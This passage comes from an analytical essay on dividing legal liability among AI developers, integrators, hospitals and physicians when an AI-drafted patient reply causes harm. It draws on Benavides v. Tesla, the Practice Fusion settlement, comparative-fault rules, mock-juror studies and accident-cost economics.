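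Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber and other business groups urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would force car makers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry and that the punitive damages are excessive. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief asking for reversal.

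The Chamber has a point about unfamiliar features, since a company needs some way to know what the law expects before it builds a car. The objection is less persuasive here because Tesla could not easily say that nobody had thought of the relevant safeguards. General Motors had sold a system since 2017 that used a camera to check whether the driver was watching and worked only on mapped highways.

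*Benavides* is the most useful of these precedents for the patient in the warfarin case. The patient's physician, like McGee, was careless while supervising software that usually worked. The *Benavides* jury could blame the supervisor for most of the harm and still hold the maker responsible for a design that made inattention more likely or more dangerous. The safeguards are also similar. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads is like blocking drafts about drugs when the medication list is missing, and checking the driver's eyes is like requiring the physician to open the list before sending the reply.

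The integrator would point out that a car is plainly a product, while a court might treat its tool as a service. It would also stress that the physician had more time than a driver does. At 62 miles per hour a car travels about 90 feet every second, so a driver who looks away may have no chance to recover. A draft does nothing until someone sends it, and the physician could have left it open while she looked at the chart. A jury might well assign the integrator less than 33% of the blame for this reason. But the extra time affects only the physician's share of the blame, and does not show that the tool was well designed.

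### The opioid alerts in Practice Fusion's software

Practice Fusion made money from drug advertising instead of charging physicians for its health-record software, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2020). The software displayed alerts that suggested care for the patient whose record was open. The company asked for and received nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to create an alert about pain. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) explains that the alert was meant to lead physicians to prescribe extended-release opioids. The alert was inconsistent with guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

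The drug maker that the settlement papers called "Pharma Co. X" was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. It pleaded guilty later in 2020 to charges that covered the payments. According to National Law Review, prosecutors alleged that drug companies had also helped design other alerts and had selected the medical guidelines behind them.

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of about $25.4 million and the money it had received from the opioid maker. Much of the rest settled civil claims, some of which alleged that the company had falsely certified what its software could do. Prosecutors charged the company with two felonies under the Anti-Kickback Statute but agreed to defer the prosecution if it cooperated. Covington describes the case as the Justice Department's first criminal action against a health-record company.

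Practice Fusion could not have avoided liability under the Anti-Kickback Statute by blaming the physicians who made the final decision on every prescription. The statute makes it a crime to take payment for recommending drugs that federal health programmes pay for, and the crime is complete once the company knowingly takes the money for that purpose. Prosecutors do not have to show that a patient was hurt or that a physician followed the recommendation.

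The physicians also had no fair chance to discount the advice, because they did not know who had paid for it. In the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), an official said that vendors who claim to offer unbiased medical information owe physicians "honesty and candor". A physician has much less reason to suspect an alert that looks like neutral guidance than to suspect a drug company's advertisement.

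The case would apply directly to a drafting tool that took money to mention a sponsor's drug in replies to patients. It would help the patient in the warfarin case much less, because nobody paid the integrator to leave out her medication list, and the omission looks like a poor decision rather than a corrupt one. The settlement also went to governments, not to patients who had become addicted. Those patients would have had to sue separately, and a physician who prescribed opioids carelessly could still be liable for malpractice.

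### Why some makers paid and others did not

The outcomes probably differed because of who was hurt and who could bring a claim. In the cases about briefs, judges sanctioned the lawyers appearing before them, and the software companies were not part of the case. The main harm was wasted time, delay and a lost motion. Benavides's family had lost a daughter and could sue the car's manufacturer. A patient with a bleeding ulcer is in a similar position. The many sanctions against lawyers are therefore a good guide to how a medical board might treat her physician, but they are poor evidence that the integrator would escape liability.

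The design's effect on attention mattered in *Benavides* because the plaintiffs centred their case on it. The judges in *Farris* did not need to ask whether CoCounsel encouraged Howe to trust a quotation, or whether it could have flagged one that appeared in no source. A patient's lawyer could ask the maker of a medical drafting tool such questions, and the experiments with planted errors would help the lawyer.

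Marketing claims counted against Tesla but did not help the lawyer who relied on LexisNexis. The lawyer had personally certified the brief and was trying to avoid a penalty. Benavides and Angulo had certified nothing, and Tesla's marketing helped explain why McGee had looked away. A patient could probably use a vendor's promises of saved time against the vendor in the same way, but those promises would not excuse the physician.

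Evidence of intent allowed prosecutors to act against Practice Fusion without an injured patient. Most vendors of drafting tools face no comparable risk, but misconduct short of corruption could still be expensive. If the integrator's emails showed that engineers had warned about missing medication lists and managers had ignored the warnings to save on model fees, the patient could ask for punitive damages, as the plaintiffs did in *Benavides*.

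That verdict is the only one of these outcomes in which a jury divided fault between an inattentive user and a maker, and it may be overturned on appeal. If the Eleventh Circuit rejected the design theory, integrators would have a strong argument that a supervisor's admitted carelessness should end the case. If the court only reduced the punitive damages, patients could still cite the verdict as their best precedent.

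## How fault is proved and divided

The *Benavides* jury could compare the driver's mistakes with Tesla's partly because the plaintiffs had data from the car. Tesla had said for years that it could not find key data about the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working with the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's computer, along with evidence that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes.

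The patient in the warfarin case needs similar records. Her physician will say that the software hid an omission, and the integrator will say that the hospital chose the settings. She cannot prove or disprove either claim using only the reply in her inbox.

### Records that show who introduced an error

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's message, or audio of the visit | What the patient said, including facts the draft left out | The hospital for messages, often the vendor for audio |
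| Prompt and inputs | Which facts the model received | The integrator or the hospital |
| Original draft | Which words the model wrote | The integrator or the hospital |
| Edit log and time on screen | What the approver changed, and how long the draft was open | The hospital |
| Versions of the model, filter and prompts | Whether an update caused the error, and who made it | The developer, the integrator and the hospital, each for its own changes |

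No single rule sets how long to keep all of this. Federal rules require American hospitals to keep medical records for at least five years, but that covers the signed note or the sent reply, not necessarily what came before it. Health systems have to decide which transcripts, prompts and confidence scores belong in the legal medical record, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*. McDermott's *All About AI Scribes* adds that recordings may fall under state retention rules if an institution keeps them, so a cautious institution has a reason not to keep any.

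Audio is often the first record to be deleted. The Permanente Medical Group kept none in a scribe trial that covered more than 300,000 consultations, according to Parsons Behle & Latimer's *Using AI to Enhance Clinical Documentation*. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold* (2025), a blog post about an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most American hospitals delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly for fear of malpractice suits. Vendors may keep their copies for longer, and Goodwin's *AI Transcription Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that some licence terms let them keep copies indefinitely. The complaint against Sharp HealthCare alleges that copies were kept for about 30 days, according to Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a vendor's account of the suit.

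Patients usually have at least a year to sue for malpractice, so the evidence may be deleted before they find a lawyer. That deletion may be lawful. In federal court, a party must start preserving evidence when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party destroyed them to keep them from the other side. Routine deletion after 30 days seldom meets that test.

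The patient in the warfarin case was in hospital within a week, so a lawyer who acted quickly could demand the prompt and the logs while they probably still existed. If the prompt was gone, an expert might recreate it by sending the same message through the tool. That works only if nobody has since changed the filter, the instructions or the model, so the version records matter.

Institutions have respectable reasons to delete records. Recordings of consultations are intimate, and Goodwin notes that searchable transcripts give lawyers more to demand and review in any dispute. But deletion can hurt a careful physician, who may need the log to show that she opened the medication list before sending the reply.

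Some records prove less than they appear to. According to Glacis, the Sharp complaint alleges that Abridge's software added statements to patients' charts saying they had consented to being recorded, when nobody had told them about the recording. If so, those statements are evidence only of how the software works. A notice that a named person "reviewed and edited" a reply has the same defect if the software writes it before the review. Time on screen is better evidence, but mainly for showing that a review was inadequate. A draft that was open for four seconds almost certainly did not get a proper check, but four minutes on screen doesn't prove that the physician read it, because they may have been on the telephone.

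### The patient who asked for the recording

A Washington State judge ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that a patient had no legal right to an AI scribe's recording of her medical appointment, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* Gail Renee Raphael wanted the audio of her last appointment with her primary care doctor, in March 2026. The Clark County Superior Court judge ruled against her because the audio served an "administrative purpose", much like a doctor's handwritten notes. The American Medical Association, which had filed a brief opposing access, calls the ruling one of the first of its kind in the country.

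The federal privacy law HIPAA gives patients the right to see and correct a "designated record set", which includes their medical and billing records. It is unclear whether audio belongs in that set. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* advises organisations to settle this in their own policies, so two hospitals with the same scribe could treat the same patient request for audio differently.

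The comparison with handwritten notes is not very convincing, because a doctor's notes contain only what the doctor thought worth writing down, whereas a recording also contains what the scribe left out. In one variation of the warfarin case, the patient told a colleague of her physician that she took warfarin, and a scribe omitted it from the note. The recording would be the best proof that she had said so. Without it, a jury would have to weigh her word against a signed note.

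*Raphael* is a trial court decision, so it does not bind other courts. It also concerns a patient's right of access, which is narrower than a court's power to make a defendant produce evidence. A patient who sues for malpractice can demand the audio even if it is not part of her medical record, as long as someone has kept it. The ruling mostly affects patients who are still deciding whether they have a case. They may have to sue before hearing the recording, and a good malpractice lawyer will hesitate to file without having heard it.

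New state laws on scribes do little to help these patients. Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure before recording, and Rhode Island requires notice to the patient and a review of the note, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens in on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026). A patient who knows about the recording can at least ask for it promptly. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) recommends that hospitals sign contracts that settle who owns and controls the output. Without such a clause, a hospital might be unable to get the evidence for its own defence from the vendor.

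### If the patient is partly at fault

After hearing the evidence, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and state law determines who pays how much. The patient's own share is subtracted from her damages first. Suppose her damages are $1,000,000 and the jury finds her 10% at fault because her pharmacist had warned her about ibuprofen. Under comparative fault, she can recover $900,000.

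Some states, including California and New York, apply this rule at any percentage, so a patient who was 80% at fault still recovers 20% of her damages. Most states deny recovery once the patient's share of the fault reaches 50% (a 50% bar) or exceeds 50% (a 51% bar). These two limits give different results only when the jury assigns the patient exactly half the blame, which is plausible because juries like round numbers. In that case, this patient would recover $500,000 under a 51% bar and nothing under a 50% bar.

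Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a plaintiff who is even 1% at fault normally recovers nothing. *Sampson* came from Alabama and *Lowe* from Virginia, so in both states a vendor has a strong reason to look for a mistake by the patient.

### Dividing $1,000,000 when the integrator is insolvent

Now suppose the patient did nothing wrong, and the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the model developer, 30% to the integrator, 20% to the hospital and 30% to the physician. If all four can pay, she collects her $1,000,000 under any of the usual rules. But suppose the integrator is a bankrupt start-up with no insurance for the claim.

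Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and whoever pays can then seek contributions from the others. Many states have compromises between the two.

| Rule | What the patient collects | Who bears the integrator's $300,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several liability | $700,000 | The patient |
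| Several liability, with reallocation of unpaid shares | $1,000,000 | The developer, the hospital and the physician |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $700,000 | The patient |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | Whoever pays the patient, less any contributions from the others |

With reallocation, courts usually divide the missing share in proportion to the remaining defendants' fault, here 20 to 20 to 30. The developer and the hospital would each pay about $286,000, and the physician would pay about $429,000 instead of $300,000. Contribution under joint and several liability can produce the same final division, but the defendant who paid first has to pursue the others.

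If the hospital employs the physician, as most do, it answers for her 30% of the fault as well as its own 20%. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. In the warfarin case the hospital's total would be 50%, just short of a 51% threshold. If the jury moved one percentage point from the developer to the physician, and the court added the shares as Pennsylvania's did, the patient would collect $300,000 more.

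Several liability also makes it risky to sue only the easiest target. Many states let defendants ask the jury to assign fault to companies that the patient has not sued. If she sued only the physician and the hospital, and the jury divided the fault the same way, she would collect $500,000 even if the developer and the integrator had plenty of money. The physician's lawyer would then have a strong reason to prove that the software was to blame, and the integrator would not be in court to respond.

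A fair objection to joint and several liability is that a developer with 20% of the fault could pay for everything merely because it is rich. But when a company fails, somebody has to bear the loss, and under several liability it falls on the only person in the example who did nothing wrong. Reallocation seems the better compromise because no solvent defendant has to bear the whole shortfall.

### Malpractice caps and the choice of defendant

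Many states cap damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, and the caps may protect only clinicians and health care institutions. Texas, for example, limits these damages to $250,000 from all the physicians in a case combined and another $250,000 from a single hospital. The cap does not apply to medical bills or lost wages.

Suppose $600,000 of the patient's $1,000,000 is for pain and suffering. If the physician alone were at fault, the patient would recover $650,000 in Texas. If the integrator alone were at fault, she could recover the full $1,000,000, because a software company is not a health care provider.

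The plaintiff in California's *Rashidi v. Moser* (2014), Hamid Rashidi, went blind in one eye after a physician injected tiny particles into an artery to stop a severe nosebleed. The maker of the particles settled for $2 million before trial. The jury then awarded Rashidi $1,325,000 against the physician for pain, suffering and other non-economic harm, which the state's cap reduced to $250,000. The California Supreme Court held that the physician could not use the settlement to reduce that sum further.

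Caps therefore give a badly injured patient a reason to add the vendor to the suit, despite the cost of experts who can explain the software. They matter less if the jury spreads the fault among several parties. If the physician is 30% at fault, the physician's share of the pain and suffering award would be $180,000, which is below the Texas limit if the court divides the award before applying the cap. Caps also matter little to a patient whose losses are mostly medical bills.

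### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

A new Colorado law divides fault between AI companies and their customers, but it would not help this patient. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaces a 2024 act on "high-risk" AI systems and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the new act covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision. These include decisions about access to jobs, housing, loans and health care.

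The act requires courts to allocate relative fault between developers and deployers, but only in suits for unlawful discrimination under state law. If a hospital's software unlawfully ranked disabled patients lower for a scarce specialist appointment, a court would compare the developer's failings with the hospital's. The developer would be liable only if the hospital had used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or otherwise provided for. The act does not create joint and several liability or change existing rules on it. It also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so an indemnity like those in many AI contracts could not override the court's allocation.

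The warfarin draft was bad advice, not discrimination, so her claim would fall under Colorado's ordinary rules, which already make most defendants liable only for their own percentage of the fault. The act's other duties would not apply to the tool either. The act excludes some tools used solely to draft or summarise information for human review, and it exempts most health care providers and FDA-regulated devices from its disclosure and record-keeping sections. Developers and deployers still covered must keep records such as version identifiers and change logs for at least three years.

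The act's definition of "meaningful human review" would be useful elsewhere. It requires a trained reviewer who considers the available primary evidence, does not default to the software's output, and has enough information to understand the software's limitations and the categories of its inputs. The physician in the warfarin case did not consider the primary evidence, because she did not open the chart. The integrator and the hospital also left her without enough information about the model's inputs, since nothing on the screen showed that it had no medication list.

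### What mock jurors do with AI evidence

The percentages in the worked example are invented, and no statute specifies how a jury should choose them. A few experiments suggest what might raise or lower them.

In Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's 2021 study of 2,000 American adults, an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care to a physician, who accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a physician who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. But when the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the physician. A lawyer would find this odd, because standard care is normally a physician's safest defence.

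In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,334 American adults to versions of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. The share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, which is not a statistically significant difference, and 73% when the AI had spotted it and the radiologist had disagreed. The cancer case showed the same pattern, with 65%, 64% and 79%.

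Some participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. In the brain bleed case, knowing this cut support for the patient from 73% to 49% when the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. The drop in the cancer case was much smaller. An error rate can help a physician explain why she did not trust a tool, so physicians have a selfish reason to want vendors to publish error rates.

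In a follow-up with another brain bleed that the AI had flagged, Bernstein's group varied when the radiologist looked at the scan. About three quarters of participants sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with just over half if the radiologist had read it both before and after. A physician who reviews an AI draft is usually in the weaker position, because she sees the finished answer before she has thought about the question. A log showing that she opened the chart before the draft might help her case with a jury.

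In all these experiments the physician was the only defendant, so participants could not shift blame to a vendor. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues offered that choice to 199 Americans recruited online, each of whom judged two of four accidents involving generative AI. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it (closer to a vendor than to a hospital) and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again.

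About 36% of participants had blamed the AI itself in at least one accident. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%), at least some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim rather than to the company behind it.

That figure overstates the problem, because someone who removes the AI and scales up everyone else's share in proportion will raise the user's percentage without judging the user more harshly. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the user, the victim or both in 26 of 95 responses (27%). Some of those shifts may be second thoughts, since no comparison group answered the question twice with the AI still on the list.

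Three participants initially assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but they reallocated it differently once the AI could no longer be given a share. The first gave the AI's whole share to the company and left the victim at 10%. The second raised all the remaining shares in proportion, which put the victim at 12%. The third raised the victim to 25% and cut the company to 30%. With damages of $1,000,000 and several liability, the company would owe $550,000 under the first allocation, $470,000 under the second and $300,000 under the third. The victim would recover $900,000, $880,000 and $750,000, respectively.

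The researchers also told some participants about rules such as the 50% bar and showed them what each percentage would mean in dollars. Only 10 of 258 responses crossed a threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had not heard about it. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim, and gave nearly the same explanation as before. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could impose joint and several liability on careless deployers and users of generative AI without tempting juries to invent fault. That conclusion is reasonable but tentative, because the study had only 199 participants and they never deliberated together.

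### Elish's moral crumple zone

The worry is that the physician will become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" and take the blame for everyone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame went to the operators. A light in the control room showed that the system had ordered a valve to close, but not whether the valve had actually closed. Similarly, the physician in the warfarin case could see an answer on the screen but not what it was based on.

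The experiments only partly support the idea that people automatically blame the nearest human for a machine's mistake. Bernstein's participants were no harsher on a radiologist whose AI had missed the same bleed, and Tobia's were fairly lenient towards physicians who followed unusual advice. Some of Nguyen's participants moved the AI's share to its user, as Elish would predict, but nearly as many moved it to the victim, who was not operating the AI. The earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues review is also mixed. One study found that people blamed human drivers more than automated ones when both made mistakes, another found the reverse, and a third found that people expected developers to pay more than users.

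*Benavides* is no better an example of Elish's crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for something beyond their control. The driver received twice Tesla's share of the blame, but he had plainly been careless, and Tesla was also held responsible. The physician could have opened the chart, so she deserves some of the blame. A jury that gave her 30% would not be making her a crumple zone, but one that gave her 90% probably would, because she had no say in the filter, the missing notice or, perhaps, the number of messages she had to answer.

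The records may do more than jurors' instincts to direct blame at the physician. The hospital's log can show to the second how long she spent on the draft, and her name is on the reply. The evidence against the other parties is in prompts, filter rules and old model versions. The patient may not know these exist, and their holders may already have deleted them. A jury that sees only the log will naturally focus on her.

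A physician's employer or its insurer will usually pay the damages, but she can still be blamed. American insurers and hospitals must report malpractice payments made on behalf of a named physician to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals check before they give a physician privileges. The integrator's share of the same settlement would not appear there.

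## How the division of liability changes incentives for safety

A physician has a reason to check drafts carefully because an error could lead to an entry in the National Practitioner Data Bank. The integrator has no such record to protect. Its reasons to improve the software are to reduce the damages it expects to pay and to charge hospitals more for a safer tool. Both the damages and the price depend on how the law divides liability.

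### The costs of accidents and of preventing them

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This means accepting some accidents, because preventing every one would cost more than the injuries do. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the mathematics, notably in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

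Applied to AI drafts, the model has two kinds of care. Let x be the vendor's spending on safer drafts and y the cost of the time professionals spend reviewing them, both per draft. The chance that a draft injures someone is p(x,y), which falls as either kind of care increases, and L is the average loss from an injury. The best combination of x and y minimises

x + y + p(x,y)L

At that point, one more dollar of care from either party would prevent only about a dollar's worth of injuries. The vendor's care and the reviewer's care can also partly replace each other. Improving the drafts prevents fewer injuries if reviewers already catch most errors, and careful review prevents fewer injuries if the drafts contain few errors. How carefully a physician ought to review drafts therefore depends on how good the drafts are.

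Calabresi called the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider". In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff suggested that a court could ask which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The court would then not need to calculate the costs itself.

Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association (AMA) makes nearly the same argument about medical AI. In an interview with TechNation, he places liability with whoever is best suited to mitigate the risk, and says this will often be the developer, the vendor or the organisation that bought the tool. He is right about faults that appear only across many patients. The AMA says a federal civil rights rule, which it opposed, requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and mitigate discriminatory harm from algorithms. A physician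 who sees one draft at a time can hardly notice that a model gives vaguer answers to patients who write poor English, but a vendor could test for it.

The warfarin case is harder because both sides could easily have taken a precaution. The integrator could have sent the medication list, and the physician could have opened it.

### A million drafts a year

Suppose a tool writes one million drafts a year, and 10,000 of them contain a harmful error. Quick review catches 60% of the errors. Most of the other 4,000 do little damage, but a few do a great deal. On average, each costs patients $500, so the yearly loss is $2.0 million.

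Careful review catches 90% and would save $1.5 million of that loss. It also takes 50 more seconds per draft, or nearly 13,900 hours a year. At $150 an hour, the extra time costs about $2.08 million, more than the review would save.

The vendor could instead spend $0.8 million a year on a fix that halves the number of errors. Under quick review, that saves $1.0 million. All these figures are invented, and they assume that reviewers catch a larger share of errors than the physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, who caught only about a third of the planted errors.

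The totals in the table include the cost of the fix, the cost of the extra review time and the remaining losses. They exclude the cost of quick review, which is the same in every row. The last column is based on careful review taking only 20 more seconds.

| Vendor's fix | Review | Patients' losses | Total cost at 50 extra seconds | Total cost at 20 extra seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
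| No | Quick | $2.00m | $2.00m | $2.00m |
| No | Careful | $0.50m | $2.58m | $1.33m |
| Yes | Quick | $1.00m | $1.80m | $1.80m |
| Yes | Careful | $0.25m | $3.13m | $1.88m |

At 50 seconds, the best arrangement combines the fix with quick review, so the vendor is the cheapest cost avoider. But if the hospital and its physicians pay for every injury, the vendor would spend $0.8 million on the fix and save nothing, so it will not make the fix unless customers pay for it.

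A vendor that pays a fixed share of the losses may still not make the fix. With a 30% share, the fix saves the vendor $0.3 million but costs it $0.8 million, and the vendor gains only if its share is above 80%. More generally, a vendor that pays 30% of the losses will stop improving its product once another dollar spent on safety prevents less than $3.33 of injuries. A vendor that expected to pay 33%, the share of responsibility the *Benavides* jury assigned to Tesla, would not make this fix either, even though many people considered that verdict a heavy defeat for the company.

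The 80% threshold depends heavily on scale. Reviewers have to check every draft, whereas an engineer can often fix the software once for all customers. If the same $0.8 million fix served ten hospitals with a million drafts each, it would save $10 million, and a vendor bearing more than 8% of the losses would gain by making it. Sending the medication list with a million messages might cost only $1,000 in model fees, so even a small share of the losses could justify it. A low share of liability mainly discourages expensive improvements and improvements to products with few users.

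### Negligence, strict liability and informed buyers

American judges sometimes explain negligence in similar terms. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. The vendor is negligent by that test, because it could have prevented $1.0 million of injuries for $0.8 million. Physicians who review quickly are not negligent, because carefully reviewing every draft would cost more than it saved.

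If courts applied the test accurately, a vendor that didn't make the fix would pay the whole $1.0 million the fix would have saved, so the vendor would make it. It would then owe nothing for the remaining $1.0 million in injuries, because it would have taken reasonable care. Patients would bear that loss themselves.

The vendor's incentive to make the fix weakens if jurors also blame the physicians. If a jury finds quick review careless and assigns 70% of the fault to the physicians, the vendor pays $0.3 million for skipping the fix and is better off skipping it. In most cases that reach a jury, both the vendor and the physician will have failed. In theory this should not happen often, because a physician who expects to be sued for careless review will review properly, leaving the vendor as the only careless party.

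Under strict liability, a court does not have to determine whether a fix existed. A vendor that pays for every injury will look for improvements that no patient's lawyer would have thought of. But if physicians pay nothing whatever they do, liability gives them no reason to review drafts. Without review, the 10,000 errors would cost $5.0 million, or $2.5 million with the fix.

Shavell's solution combines strict liability with a defence for the victim's own carelessness. It needs some adjustment here because the reviewer is not the victim. A patient who takes ibuprofen has a reason to be careful because her own stomach could bleed, but her physician does not bear that risk. The physician therefore has to remain liable for careless review, while the vendor pays for errors that careful reviewers would reasonably miss.

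Shavell emphasised that strict liability also affects how much people use a tool. If the vendor in the example makes the fix and pays the remaining $1.0 million, it has to charge about $1 more per draft. At $150 an hour, a physician has to save 24 seconds for a draft to be worth that dollar. The drafts at the New York health system saved about 20 seconds. On those figures, physicians should write the replies themselves, unless their unaided replies would injure patients too. Under negligence, the price doesn't include the extra dollar, so the hospital may use the tool for messages where the time saved is worth less than the injuries.

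An informed buyer can give the vendor the same incentive without a lawsuit. Suppose the hospital pays for all the injuries. It would gain $1.0 million from the fix, so it could offer the vendor $0.9 million a year to make it, and each side would be $0.1 million better off. The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in 1960: if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the efficient precaution whichever of them the law holds liable. But the hospital must be able to tell whether the vendor has made the fix. It must also actually be paying for the injuries, because if patients don't seek compensation, neither company has a financial reason to bargain.

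### When careful review is the cheaper precaution

In the last column of the table, the one changed assumption is that careful review takes only 20 more seconds. The extra time then costs $0.83 million and saves $1.5 million. Careful review without the fix has the lowest total, $1.33 million, and the fix is no longer worth making because reviewers would catch most of the errors it removes.

The vendor largely determines how long review takes, which weakens the apparent case for putting the loss on physicians. A physician who has to leave the message, find the medication list and come back might need 50 seconds to review a draft. With the list beside the draft, she might need 20. A vendor that bears no losses has little reason to build that screen unless a hospital asks for it.

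Checking drafts about drugs more carefully can be worthwhile even though checking every draft that way is not. Perhaps 50,000 of the million drafts answer questions about drugs, and these contain 3,000 of the 10,000 harmful errors. Spending 50 more seconds on each of them would cost about $104,000 a year. If that raised the share of errors caught from 60% to 90%, it would catch 900 more errors and save $450,000.

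The physician in the warfarin case was therefore careless by the economic test as well as the legal one, since the question was obviously about a drug. The calculation also suggests that hospitals should allow more time for risky messages instead of asking physicians to review every message thoroughly, which few will do with dozens waiting.

### Why the incentives fail in practice

The example assumes that the hospital knows how many errors each tool makes, but Fox and colleagues showed that an error rate depends heavily on how strictly someone counts. A vendor that spends $0.8 million on a real improvement may be unable to prove it, while a competitor can advertise a similar figure by counting leniently. George Akerlof described the result in his 1970 paper on used cars. If buyers cannot recognise quality, they will not pay for it, and good products leave the market.

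An indemnity could solve part of this problem. A promise to cover patients' injuries costs the vendor $1.0 million a year if it has made the fix and $2.0 million if it has not. The hospital could then compare the prices of two tools that come with the same promise, instead of comparing error rates it cannot check. Silvertooth makes a commercial version of this argument, predicting that vendors who offer real indemnification and clear performance claims will win the careful clinicians who recommend products to others. That may be optimistic, since many clinicians never read the terms. Silvertooth also thinks investors should ask founders how they divide liability with clinicians, because investors can tell from the answer whether the founders have thought about how the product might fail.

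Even a perfect liability rule gives a company less incentive for safety if the company can't pay the damages. For example, a start-up with $1 million in assets might be strictly liable for every injury. If it leaves its product as it is, it owes $2.0 million and goes bankrupt. Spending $0.8 million on a safety fix would cut the damages to $1.0 million, but the start-up would have only $0.2 million left and would still go bankrupt. Its owners therefore gain nothing from making the product safer. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

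Insurance also weakens the physician's incentive to review drafts carefully. Malpractice premiums in the United States depend mostly on specialty and location, so a physician who reviews every draft carefully pays about the same as one who does not. Careful review also takes time. An extra 50 seconds on each of 60 messages a day would add up to 50 minutes. Insurance cannot cover the worry, the days spent on a lawsuit or the report to the Data Bank, and these can make a physician more cautious than the patient's loss would justify.

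Many injuries never lead to a claim. In 1991 Localio and colleagues reported that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals had sued. Even if one missed error in ten led to payment, a fully liable vendor would save only $0.1 million by making the fix. Courts could multiply the damages by ten to make up for claims never brought, but they do not normally calculate punitive damages that way.

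Patients who do suspect an AI error face further obstacles. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, says it is hard to get information about how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design and prove that the AI caused the injury. The defendants may also blame one another. Mello includes "redress potential" in a method for assessing the risk of an AI tool, alongside the likelihood of errors, the opportunity to catch them and the harm they could do. Redress depends partly on how severe the injury is and whether a plaintiff's lawyer would want the patient as a client. This is useful to a hospital estimating its legal exposure, but it also shows the weakness of relying on lawsuits, because a tool that causes many minor injuries may look safer to the hospital's lawyers than one that causes a few severe ones.

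Liability can also discourage people from using good tools. In 2019, W. Nicholson Price and colleagues warned in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that the law encouraged physicians to use AI only to confirm what they had already decided, according to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. The AMA told the federal government in 2025 that concern about liability made physicians hesitant to adopt AI, and asked for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors.

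The cost of such hesitation depends on how much time the tool saves. If each draft in the example saved a minute, the time would be worth $2.5 million a year, more than the $1.8 million cost of errors and the fix. Physicians who avoided the tool out of fear would waste the $700,000 difference. If each draft saved only 20 seconds, the time would be worth about $830,000, and they might be right to avoid the tool. Surveys that report hesitation rarely distinguish between these two cases.

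### The AMA's framework and its proposed shield

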